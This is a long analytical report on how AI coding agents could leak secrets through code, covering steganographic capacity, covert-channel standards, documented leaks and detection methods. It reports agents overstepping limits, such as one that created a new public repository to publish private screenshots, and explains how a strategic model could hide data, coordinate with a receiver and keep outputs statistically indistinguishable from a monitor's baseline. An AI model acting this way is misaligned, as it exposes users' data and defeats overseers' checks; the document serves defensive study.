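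Choi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick solve the same programming-contest problems and examined 250 files from each. They counted two bits for each variable, because its name could follow any of four styles, and one bit for each place where the code used an expression from one of eight pairs of interchangeable expressions. The GPT-4.1 files averaged 92.1 usable bits and the Llama 4 files 51.7.

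Most of that difference comes from file length. GPT-4.1's files averaged about 109 lines and Llama 4's about 59, so both models' files could carry between 0.8 and 0.9 bits per line. GPT-4.1's files ranged from 32 to 403 bits, with a median of 77. No file from either model had fewer than 32 bits, the minimum that the scheme requires. Files with less capacity may have dropped out of the sample, which would make the averages somewhat high.

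At the same density, the forty-line refund fix could carry about 34 bits. The real figure would probably be lower, because an agent editing an existing module has to use the variable names already there.

The payload in Choi and colleagues' scheme is 24 bits, however much room the file has. The remaining room goes to check bits and repetition, so that the identifier can survive some editing. This largely explains the gap between 92.1 and 24 bits, and a sender who expects somebody to tidy the code would have to give up a similar amount of room. With no editing, Choi and colleagues recovered the identifier from all 1,750 files they tested, most of them written by people. Earlier methods that mark code after a model has written it carried four bits, enough for 16 identifiers.

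Researchers using other schemes have reported much less room in similar code. In *MATRIX*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to place a four-bit message, plus three check bits, in 760 Python programs by GPT-4. The message fitted in only 361 programs, and an earlier scheme worked in only three. These results do not really conflict with those of Choi and colleagues, who count every place in the code separately, while the *MATRIX* method uses several places for each bit. The problems were different too. Generated code has more room for a message than the earlier scheme's result alone would suggest.

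The information recovered from generated code can also be less than the stated payload. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) embedded an eight-bit message while the model was writing and recovered 80% to 89% of the bits correctly, depending on the model. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, that is 2.3 to 3.9 bits of mutual information per program. Embedding the message also reduced the share of HumanEval problems solved, for example from 34.8% to 27.0% with DeepSeek-Coder. Similarly, Park and colleagues' model solved 26.2% of a set of Python problems while carrying a 16-bit payload, compared with 36.8% when the watermark recorded only that a model had written the code.

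### Why these are not upper bounds

An experiment with one scheme gives a lower bound on how many bits can get through. An upper bound has to hold for every scheme, including unpublished ones. To find one, the company would have to count all the programs its reviewer would accept, or estimate the entropy of everything the model might write. None of these studies does either for a pull request.

The figure of 92.1 bits leaves out most of the choices available in a code change. It covers naming styles and eight pairs of expressions, but not the wording of names or any other layer of the change. A comment that the agent could word in 256 acceptable ways would add eight bits. Ten such comments would add 80 bits, nearly as much as the total Choi and colleagues counted in an average GPT-4.1 file.

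For a particular company the figure could also be too high. About 70% of those 92.1 bits come from naming styles, and they are available only if the reviewer accepts a file that mixes four styles. Most teams would not. An automatic check that enforces a single style would cut the count to about 27 bits for GPT-4.1 and 15 for Llama 4, though it would not limit what the comments can carry.

The watermark figures are therefore most useful as a planning assumption. Researchers have already hidden 24 bits in a file of unedited code, so a defender can reasonably assume that a file can leak that much, but has no basis for treating 92 bits as the maximum.

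### A key and a gigabyte

To send a secret of *S* bits through a channel that carries *C* bits per file, the sender needs *S* ÷ *C* files, rounded up. The table shows how many files secrets of different sizes need at three values of *C*: the average number of bits a GPT-4.1 file can carry, the same average for Llama 4 files, and the 24-bit payload.

| Secret | Size in bits | Files at 92.1 bits | Files at 51.7 bits | Files at 24 bits |
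|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A nine-digit identity number | 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A password of 12 random keyboard characters | 79 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| An encryption key | 128 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| One yes-or-no fact about each of 10,000 customers | 10,000 | 109 | 194 | 417 |
| A megabyte | 8 million | 87,000 | 155,000 | 333,000 |
| A gigabyte | 8 billion | 87 million | 155 million | 333 million |

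The first two columns of file counts assume that the sender uses all the capacity Choi and colleagues counted and reserves none of it for check bits. They also assume that the reviewer raises no objections, nobody edits the code, and the receiver gets every file and knows how to read it. The calculation also treats each file as new and of average size. If each file carried only the 32-bit minimum, the encryption key would need four files instead of two. The 24-bit column allows for check bits and repetition, so it is the most realistic of the three for code that somebody might edit.

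Other assumptions make the table understate how easily a secret could leak. The table leaves out comments, commit messages and every other part of the change that the scheme does not use. It also assumes that the secret will not compress, which is right for a random key but not for a gigabyte of logs. The logs might shrink to a tenth of their size and then need about nine million files instead of 87 million. A receiver who already knows part of the secret also needs fewer bits.

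These adjustments don't change the conclusions much. Passwords, keys, identity numbers and single facts about a customer are exposed at these rates, because each fits in a few files and an agent can write that many in an afternoon. The payment company's full database is much safer. If its agents published 1,000 average GPT-4.1 files a day, a gigabyte would take about 238 years to leak at 92.1 bits per file. A megabyte, enough for a customer list or the source code of a private module, would take 87 days. The risk to medium-sized secrets like these depends more on how much code the company publishes than on how cleverly the agent hides data.

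## Why a low capacity may not mean low harm

A slow hidden channel may be a minor threat to a large database but a serious one to a password or a single fact about a company. Judging channels by their speed, as US security agencies have done since the 1980s, can badly underrate the danger to such small secrets. The number of files needed to leak a secret also measures speed, so it has the same limitation.

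### Official limits

The best-known limits come from the Orange Book, a Department of Defense (1985) standard for grading computer systems. The department considered a covert channel's rate high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, about the speed of many terminals at the time. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if data could leak as fast as an ordinary device displayed it. The department considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, because removing them could slow the system down too much. It also wanted systems to be able to log, wherever possible, the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

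These figures were only guidelines, and a slow channel can still leak a valuable secret quickly. Millen points out that a 512-bit encryption key would not stay secret for long at one bit per second. At that rate, the whole key would leak in less than nine minutes.

In 1993 the National Computer Security Center published a longer guide, the *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*. Its summary of the Orange Book is stricter than the original because it calls for developers to eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second wherever possible and ignore slower ones. But the guide says no specific policy justifies a limit of either 0.1 or one bit per second. The right limit depends on the data, and the guide gives two examples.

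In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate the Orange Book considered high, would leak an image about every 200 seconds, or 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide treats this threat as negligible, partly because a sender would have to run the channel for so long that an audit would probably reveal it.

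In the other, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, 100,000 times slower than the harmless one, would leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving it exposed for the rest of the eight hours. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key would expire before it had fully leaked.

The payment company's pull requests would easily meet the old limits. If the company published 100 files a day and each leaked 24 bits, an amount researchers have already put in a file, the average rate would be 0.028 bits per second. Under the Center's summary, developers could ignore such a channel. Yet six of those files would be enough to leak a 128-bit key, and the company would publish that many in about an hour and a half.

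The current US catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sets no numerical limit on the rate of covert channels. In its covert-channel control, SC-31, which an August 2025 update left unchanged, NIST asks organisations to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum rate. An optional enhancement has them reduce that rate to a value they choose. According to the copy of the control at csf.tools, *SC-31*, none of NIST's baselines (its default sets of controls) include this enhancement, so an organisation has to decide for itself that it needs a limit.

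Under another NIST enhancement, organisations measure the channels in their working systems to help determine how much information can leak before it affects their operations. This reasoning assumes that harm grows with the amount leaked, which is true of satellite images but not of encryption keys.

### A channel with zero capacity

In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) objected to relying on capacity alone. Capacity is a long-run average, so it describes long messages sent over long periods. It can be zero even when a short message gets through perfectly.

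Their example is a channel that carries one bit per use without errors but takes twice as long each time. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 ticks in total, so the capacity in bits per tick is

*C* = lim<sub>*n*→∞</sub> *n* ÷ (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) = 0

The time grows so much faster than the message that the average rate falls to zero, but the channel still delivers four bits in the first 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang describe another, simpler channel with zero capacity, which delivers 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards.

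Something similar could happen with a coding agent. Suppose it leaks a 79-bit password in its first week, and the company then replaces it with an agent that leaks nothing. The average leak rate falls towards zero over the following years, but the receiver still has the password.

To deal with such cases, Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion, a rule about which short leaks a system's owner will tolerate. It specifies the length of the message in bits, how long it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. The owner would apply it alongside a capacity limit and tighten it for more sensitive data. They did not recommend values, but the payment company might decide, for example, that nobody should be able to receive ten bits in a month with 90% accuracy.

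Some secrets must arrive much more accurately than others to be useful. If each bit of a 128-bit key has a 90% chance of being right, the key will arrive with about 13 wrong bits, and it won't work until the receiver finds and corrects them. But a yes-or-no answer with a 90% chance of being right may be reliable enough for someone to buy shares based on it.

The small message criterion is clearly better than capacity for judging a coding agent, which may need only a few pull requests to do damage. However, it treats all messages of the same length alike, even though one bit could reveal something as trivial as whether a log file was empty or as sensitive as whether a customer is bankrupt.

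### A sender that chooses what to leak

Schroeder de Witt builds an argument on this difference. The starting point is Lampson's customer, whose only remaining guarantee is a limit on how many bits can leak in total. Schroeder de Witt then assumes that the service and its owner can both reason and that they know many of the same things about the world.

Shared knowledge can let people coordinate without talking. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock, because each expects the other to think of it. Such obvious choices are called Schelling points, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied them. In Schroeder de Witt's argument, the obvious choice is a question about the confidential data.

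If an ordinary program leaks part of a person's financial record, there is no reason to expect it to be the most harmful part. A sender that can reason can look for a short fact that would do a lot of damage, such as an overall credit score. If the receiver can work out that the score is the fact to expect, the sender doesn't need to use any bits to identify it. The message only has to contain the score, or a single bit if the question is whether the person is likely to default on a loan.

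Even when the limit on leaked bits holds, it does not limit the harm those bits can do. If the most harmful fact fits in a single bit, reducing the capacity from 1,000 bits to ten might make almost no difference.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be described as compression, with the knowledge that sender and receiver share serving as a codebook. But Lampson's kind of bound already allows for any code, however clever. The new difficulty, according to Schroeder de Witt, is that the sender chooses what to compress according to the harm it will do.

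Researchers already knew that the harm a leak causes can be out of proportion to the amount of information leaked. Those studying quantitative information flow, or how much a system reveals, often measure a leak by what an attacker gains from it. Schroeder de Witt describes the analyst in that work as specifying in advance what the attacker values. Here, the communicating agents can themselves choose the fact that would have the greatest effect. This is a fairly narrow addition, but it matters for a coding agent, which may read thousands of files and is good at working out what they mean.

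According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it does not select the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to single out the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

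The condition about the sender should also cover anyone who might have designed or instructed it. An old-fashioned Trojan horse cannot reason, but its author could have written it to look for credit scores. The company therefore has to consider these people's aims as well as the sender's own abilities.

The condition about capacity works well when the harm depends on leaking many bits, as with the satellite images. For a yes-or-no question, it is too weak as stated. The tidied refund fix had a capacity of 0.53 bits, less than the one bit of entropy in a question with two equally likely answers, but it still left the receiver 90% sure of the answer. If the agent repeated the answer in three such changes, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. A company should use the stricter standard that Schroeder de Witt applies elsewhere in the note, under which the channel must carry almost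 no information about the damaging fact.

### Two secrets under a one-bit limit

Suppose the payment company could somehow limit its agent to leaking one bit in total. The agent knows two secrets. One is a random 256-bit encryption key. The other is whether a larger firm is about to buy the company, which the agent has inferred from unfinished code for merging the two firms' customer accounts.

A one-bit message can at most double the receiver's chance of guessing a secret. A receiver who never gets the message can flip a coin instead. The coin matches the missing bit half the time, so this receiver guesses correctly at least half as often as one who got the message. By the same reasoning, a message of *C* bits can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2<sup>*C*</sup>.

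A one-bit leak improves the receiver's chance of guessing the key from one in 2<sup>256</sup> to one in 2<sup>255</sup>, which is still hopeless. Even a 24-bit leak would improve it only to one in 2<sup>232</sup>. But if the receiver thought yes and no were equally likely for the sale, one bit improves the chance of guessing correctly from a half to certainty, so a one-bit limit that protects the key almost completely gives the secret about the sale no protection.

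An outsider might think a sale much less likely, say 2%. The answer then has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so the company would have to reduce the capacity further to satisfy Schroeder de Witt's condition. A "yes" would also be more valuable, because hardly anyone else would expect it.

The key is safe under this limit only because it is random. Even a long password can leak through a single bit if the database still uses the supplier's default, because the receiver only needs to learn that nobody has changed it.

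The harm also depends on whether the limit is one bit in total or one bit per pull request. At one bit per pull request, the full key could leak after 256 of them. But if the company published 100 pull requests a month and replaced the key monthly, at most 100 bits of any key could leak before it expired, and the receiver would still have 156 bits to guess. The Center applied the same reasoning to its eight-hour keys. Replacing the key doesn't help protect the sale, since the company can't replace that fact and a single pull request is enough to reveal it.

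### What the sender and receiver would have to share

For such a leak to work, the agent and an outside receiver must agree on which question the message answers and how the code conveys the answer.

Agreeing on the question seems fairly easy. Anyone who follows payment companies would want to know about a sale, an undisclosed security breach or the loss of a major customer, and a language model's training data includes enough business news for it to predict this. Schroeder de Witt's note cites experiments in which language models reliably made the same obvious choices in coordination games. These results make shared knowledge plausible, but a coordination game is much simpler than a leak through a code change, and the note reports no experiment of its own.

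The agent and the receiver could also succeed with less agreement than the argument assumes. If they shared a list of 1,000 possible questions, the agent could identify one with about ten bits and answer it with one more. Eleven bits is less than half of the 24-bit payload that a file of code can carry. A lack of obvious questions therefore protects the company only if the company has already cut the channel to a few bits.

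Agreeing on how to read the code is harder. A person who reads the forty-line refund fix can't tell which choices carry hidden information, or whether any do. A second copy of the model would have a better chance, because it shares the first copy's knowledge and habits. But Schroeder de Witt notes that, in preliminary work, how reliably independent agents agreed on compatible schemes appeared to depend on shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge. A stranger reading a single pull request has little of these.

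This obstacle disappears if someone has tampered with the model or planted instructions in a bug report, because that person can decide in advance what question to ask and how to encode the answer. One damaging bit can then leak without any Schelling point. Limited shared knowledge protects only against a model that acts on its own aims and has no prior arrangement with the receiver.

Better models also make better monitors, but Schroeder de Witt argues that this mainly helps defenders find channels and reduce their capacity, which may not reduce the harm. Meanwhile, the agents get better at choosing what to send.

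The company has an advantage, however, because a question that is obvious to both the agent and an outsider should be obvious to the company as well. Its managers know about the sale, so they can ask which files would reveal it and keep the account-merging code in a separate repository, out of reach of any agent whose work the company publishes. They are less likely to think of facts that an agent could infer from many files that each look harmless.

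## What coding agents and language models have been shown to leak

The best-documented leaks by coding agents were not hidden. In autumn 2026, two security companies found passwords and internal screenshots on public GitHub pages. There is much less evidence for hidden leaks, and it comes from laboratory experiments, mostly on prose or lists of numbers, with very little on code.

### Passwords in saved approvals

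Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user's permission before it runs most commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file inside the project. The rule sometimes covers a general pattern and sometimes one exact command, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). If the exact command contains a database password, Claude Code saves the password in the file as plain text, and anyone who publishes the project with that file also publishes the password.

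The security firm Apiiro searched public GitHub for the file in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies. It counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format or was a password or token next to the address of a public server, and an AI reviewer also had to agree that it was a secret. Together, 1,122 of the copies (about 1.1%) contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords.

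Apiiro's headline total is larger, at 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. According to IT Post's Japanese article *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), this total also covers older versions of the file, a similar settings file that teams share, and saved agent conversations. The older versions account for 734 secrets, and the other added sources account for 426.

The summary of InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) breaks the total down incorrectly. It gives 1,122 secrets in the settings file and 1,160 elsewhere, which add up to only 2,282. But 1,122 is the number of files, and those files contained 1,379 secrets, which brings the total to 2,539.

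Apiiro did not try any of the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked. One company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro sells security products and has an interest in reporting a large number, but its counting rule looks fairly cautious, since it would miss, for example, a customer's name or a password for a server inside a private network.

Lakera, another security firm, had already found the same problem in published packages. *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* describes Lakera's scan of about 46,500 npm packages, which found the settings file in 428 of them. According to bdtechtalks, in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, 33 of those files contained live credentials, or one in 13, compared with one in 93 in Apiiro's search. The scans agree on the cause but don't establish a rate, because the two firms looked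 in different places and may have counted differently.

### Who put the file there

Anthropic disputes part of Apiiro's explanation. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who said that the file is meant to stay on the user's computer. Claude Code configures git, the program that records a project's versions, to ignore the file. Cherny concluded that people must have created and checked in the published copies by hand.

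Apiiro's evidence makes it hard to believe that people included the file by hand in every case. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the file, though a co-author line doesn't prove who decided to include it. The instruction to ignore the file is also stored in one user's settings on one computer, so it doesn't carry over to a colleague's machine, and it has no effect on a file that git already tracks.

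Cherny also acknowledged that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets and said Anthropic was looking into prevention. A user had already reported the problem in August 2025, and a bot closed the report the following January after 60 days without activity.

The fault lies in the harness, so even a perfectly honest model would have leaked the same passwords. IT Post reports that Apiiro reproduced the fault with two recent Claude models and compared 16 coding agents, of which only Claude Code was confirmed to save complete approved commands in a project file by default. Settings files for other tools also contain secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in the configuration files of MCP servers.

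Even these unhidden passwords can get past a scanner. Apiiro ran two widely used scanning programs on the 1,122 files. One flagged 564 files, the other flagged 643, and both missed the same 215. Scanners are good at recognising the standard formats of commercial keys, but a password that somebody made up looks like any other word in a command.

### Screenshots in public repositories

In the other investigation, the agents themselves chose to publish the material. *PixelLeak*, a report that the security company Glow released in September 2026, begins with a developer's routine request that an agent fix something on a screen and show reviewers what it looked like before and after. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but the agents worked from a command line, where they couldn't. Some of them put the images in a public repository and linked to them instead.

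Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations in more than 900 repositories. One agent had worked on a billing screen for a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, and its screenshots exposed a utility company's billing records. At a payments company, four employees had repositories that published such images through gitshot, a small open-source tool. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, and at several large organisations the agent had found the tool without help.

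These totals are Glow's own, and outsiders would struggle to check them because Glow did not name the organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). The main total also counts every image equally, whether it shows a customer's bill or a recoloured heading, so 13,000 images could contain far fewer than 13,000 facts worth protecting.

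Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the model Opus 5, using a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent noted that the repository was private and that reviewers would not see images stored there. It wrote, "so I created a new public repo", and put two screenshots in it. The agent had the facts it needed to see the problem, but treated privacy as an obstacle to showing reviewers the images. This one test on a toy project shows how the leak can happen, but not how often it does.

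The payment company could easily miss a leak like this. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its official GitHub account would miss them. A firewall that allows all traffic to GitHub would not stop the leak, because the public repository is also on GitHub.

The habit can also spread. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Together they published more than 1,000 images and screen recordings, and some of these revealed features that the vendor would not release for weeks or even months. Lampson's memoryless rule would have stopped the agents from saving the method for later sessions.

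### Credentials in agent skills

Many skills come from public marketplaces, and they often include scripts as well as instructions. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on a marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, ran the suspicious skills in an isolated environment with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify the results. They confirmed that 520 skills, about 3% of the sample, leaked credentials. Of these, 437 did so through carelessness and 83 were malicious.

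Debugging messages made up 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. For example, a developer writes a script that prints its settings, including a password, to help find faults. In an ordinary program, the message appears on the developer's own screen. When an agent runs the script, the harness adds the printed text to the record that the model reads.

Chen and colleagues count a credential as leaked if it reaches any recipient that the skill does not declare or need. Under that definition, a password that reaches only the model counts as a leak. This makes their rate hard to compare with Apiiro's, which covers secrets on public pages. But the rate matters for confinement, because a model can hide a secret in its code only if it has read that secret. A company might keep its database password out of the repository and still expose it to the agent through a badly written skill.

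Deleting a credential from a skill is also not enough. The owner has to replace it as well, because people copy skills freely and the copies may still contain it. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a skill's own files contained a credential, but credentials removed from the original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. Apiiro found the same problem with settings files, where 211 copied repositories still contained the secrets of 74 originals.

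### Agents in repositories that somebody has tampered with

An outsider can also get an agent to send data out. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a harmful script to 20 real open-source projects and running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on them with GPT-5.4 (March 2026). They left a dummy secret in the agent's environment before each of 1,920 runs and counted a leak if a stand-in server received the secret.

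The leak rate depended heavily on the task. The secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the agent had to run the project's tests, 24.9% when it had to install and build the project, 14.8% when it had to add a feature, and 8.6% when it had to fix a bug. An agent that runs the tests executes whatever the test files contain, and it seldom questioned them. An agent that fixes a bug reads and edits selected files, so it is less likely to run the planted script.

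When Zhu and colleagues added security rules to the agent's instructions, it warned the user more often, but the leaks did not clearly decrease, often because the script had already run before the warning came. Running tests was also the riskiest task with two other agents and a newer OpenAI model, although the rates varied a lot.

These rates are much higher than those from Nakibly and Babo's replays of real attacks, but the two experiments measure different weaknesses. In the replays, the model had to obey an instruction in a comment. Here it only had to run the tests, a normal part of its job, and the script carried out the attack. The 45.5% rate applies only when an attacker has already changed the repository, not to ordinary test runs.

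The script sent the secret openly over the network, where a strict firewall could block it, and none of these leaks required steganography. For the payment company, such leaks are the more pressing problem, since they have already happened to hundreds of organisations and ordinary controls would have prevented many of them. But the same controls would do little about a secret hidden in the refund fix.

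### A model trained to hide secrets

*TrojanStego* (Meier et al., 2025) showed that a tampered model can pass 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking prose with 87% accuracy. 32 bits can hold a nine-digit identity number, but a 128-bit encryption key would take at least four messages.

The result assumes an attacker with a good deal of access. The attacker has to train the model to hide data and get the victim to use that copy. The model has to encounter the secret while it works, and its output has to reach someone who knows how to read the hidden data. If the payment company uses a model hosted by a large supplier, the attacker would need to interfere with the supplier's training or replace the model afterwards. An openly published model is an easier target, because anyone can download it, retrain it and offer the altered version under a plausible name.

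The payment company would meet the remaining conditions itself, since it shows the agent its files and publishes the agent's code. However, the 87% result is for prose, and it can't be used to predict results for pull requests, because code leaves a model less choice at each step and has to pass tests. The result does show that training can produce a model that both selects a secret from its input and hides it, which a watermarking experiment does not show.

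### Traits that pass through code

Hidden transfer can also happen without the sender planning it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had this "teacher" write lists of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a plain list and trained a "student" on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same original model, without the instruction about owls.

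The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data contained only numbers. Lists from a teacher without this preference did not have that effect.

Cloud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with code. The teacher wrote Python programs, and a larger model removed any that referred, even subtly, to the teacher's favourite animal. Students trained on the remaining programs still shifted towards preferring that animal. A reviewer would have had no reason to object to any of those programs.

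The effect also occurs with harmful behavior. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, a side effect of training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. Students trained on the lists still gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 10% of the time, while the original model gave none.

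A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. For an input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by roughly *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step, of size α, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

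δ = α *J*(*x*)<sup>T</sup> *J*(*x*) Δ

Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point in similar directions:

Δ · δ = α ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher's code therefore tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways too. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The argument covers only small steps from a shared starting point, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

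Later in 2025, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues) reproduced the effect and traced much of it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the training removed most of the transfer. Small changes, such as rewording the teacher's prompts, also usually suppressed it. In code, too, most of the room for hidden data is in a minority of tokens.

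### Why subliminal learning is a poor way to steal a password

The transfer works only if the receiver trains a model on the output. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's data in a model's prompt as examples, the model did not pick up the trait. So neither an outsider nor a copy of the agent would learn anything this way by reading the refund fix. The student in the main experiments also needed about 10,000 examples, far more than one pull request would contain.

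The teacher and student must usually also share a base model. Traits generally did not pass between models from different families. They did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, apparently because both began from the same weights, which is what the calculation would predict.

The student in these experiments picks up a general tendency, which is the most important limit for confinement. Nobody put a chosen 128-bit key into the teacher's code and recovered it from the student. A key is useless unless nearly every bit is right, whereas a fondness for owls shows up when someone asks the student about animals.

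The danger is greater for companies that train models on code written by other models. If a supplier's current model has a hidden tendency, some of it might pass to a new model trained from the same base on the current model's code, even after careful filtering. A tendency to leak secrets could conceivably spread this way. This is still speculation, because the code experiment tested only harmless preferences, but suppliers have good reason to track which model wrote their training data.

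### What an untampered model can do, and what it tends to do

The watermark experiments show that code can carry hidden data, but not that a coding agent could hide it there. Choi and colleagues, for example, used a separate program to insert their identifier into finished files. An agent would have to make the choices that encode the data itself while writing a fix that works.

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) tested this ability more directly, in prose. Leading models could not hide short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions, but sometimes could with extra help. Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones are much better at most tasks, so the earlier failures are weak evidence that current models would also fail.

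No public test seems to have measured how much of a private repository's contents an agent could hide in code. Developers also don't appear to have published such a measurement for a current model in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because the payment company has no realistic leak rate for the agent it uses.

A useful test would put a random secret in the repository, so that the receiver could not succeed by guessing, and measure how many bits arrived and how often a reviewer objected. The experimenters would also have to report why the agent hid data, since doing so on request shows ability, while doing so after special training shows what tampering can achieve. Testing whether an agent is inclined to leak would require giving an untampered agent the opportunity, and perhaps a motive, without telling it to leak.

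None of the plain leaks suggests that an agent was trying to get information to an outsider. Claude Code's harness saved the passwords without any decision by the model, the agents in Glow's investigation were trying to show reviewers their work, and Codex ran a script that someone else had planted.

Apiiro and Glow could count leaks because the passwords and pictures were visible to anyone. Neither search would have found a customer's refund history that an agent had hidden in its variable names, so their results offer little reassurance about hidden leaks.

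## What inspection can detect

The payment company can inspect its agent's code before publishing it, but how much it can detect depends on what it can see. A reviewer who has only the finished pull request can detect the least. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it can also examine the calculations behind each token. If it keeps the right records, it can repeat those calculations to check that the model produced the code.

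### Known patterns and unusual text

A secret scanner compares text with a list of patterns. Many commercial keys start with a fixed prefix and have a fixed length, so a scanner can detect them without a copy of each key. The company can also give the scanner its own passwords and customer names to search for. Scanning catches accidents and crude leaks, but it misses even some passwords that nobody has tried to hide.

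*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder who controls the servers running a language model and tries to steal the model's weights by hiding them in its answers. The simplest defence it discusses is a filter that flags surface patterns, such as long runs of numbers. The filter is trivial to set up, but the intruder can easily evade it by writing the same information in another form.

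A better filter uses a second language model, trained on ordinary messages, to measure how improbable each token is. A token with probability *p* has −log2 *p* bits of surprise, which is one bit for a probability of a half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Perplexity is two raised to the average surprise per token, and the filter flags text whose perplexity is unusually high. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a capable sender can keep the perplexity low. Legitimate code can also have high perplexity, for example when it uses an in-house library that wasn't in the second model's training data, so a strict filter would flag many harmless changes.

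An inspector who knows exactly which model wrote the text can run a sharper test. Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *L²·M = C² Large Language Models are Covert Channels*, compare the surprise of each token, *h*<sub>*n*</sub>, with the model's entropy at that step, *H*<sub>*n*</sub>, which is the surprise to expect on average. Over *N* tokens, the average difference is

*D* = (1/*N*) Σ (*H*<sub>*n*</sub> − *h*<sub>*n*</sub>)

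*D* should be close to zero if the model chose its tokens in the normal way. If something interfered with the choices, improbable tokens may appear too often or too rarely, which moves *D* away from zero.

Gaure and colleagues tried this on prose from Llama 2, an open model. The test flagged text more often when it carried more hidden bits per token and when the inspector had more of it. Detecting a distortion of size ε takes roughly 1/ε² tokens, so a 1% distortion would take about 10,000. In a refund fix of 400 tokens, the inspector could detect only distortions of about 5% or more, so the company would have to pool results from many changes to detect smaller ones.

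The test also needs the model's exact probabilities, which depend on its settings and on everything the agent had read by that point. The company could reconstruct them if it ran the model itself and kept the agent's full record. Without them, hidden communication can be virtually impossible to detect, according to Gaure and colleagues.

### When there is no difference to find

All statistical tests look for a difference between normal and altered output. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin used this to define secure steganography. Let *P*<sub>C</sub>(*y*) be the probability that an honest model writes the output *y*, and *P*<sub>S</sub>(*y*) the probability that a model hiding a message writes it. The relative entropy between the two is

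*D*(*P*<sub>C</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>S</sub>) = Σ *P*<sub>C</sub>(*y*) log2 [*P*<sub>C</sub>(*y*) ÷ *P*<sub>S</sub>(*y*)]

*Semantic Steganography* (2024) gives Cachin's condition for hidden messages that nobody can distinguish from normal text: the relative entropy between the honest model's outputs and those of the model hiding messages must be zero. Relative entropy measures how much evidence, in bits, an honest output gives on average that it came from the honest model rather than the other one.

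The earlier bug has four acceptable fixes, one of which an honest model writes 97% of the time. If a sender uses all four equally often, the relative entropy is 1.76 bits. An inspector who watched an honest agent fix six such bugs would typically have evidence of about 1,500 to one that the agent was not this sender. But if a sender uses the four fixes exactly as often as an honest model would, the relative entropy is zero, and watching more fixes would not help.

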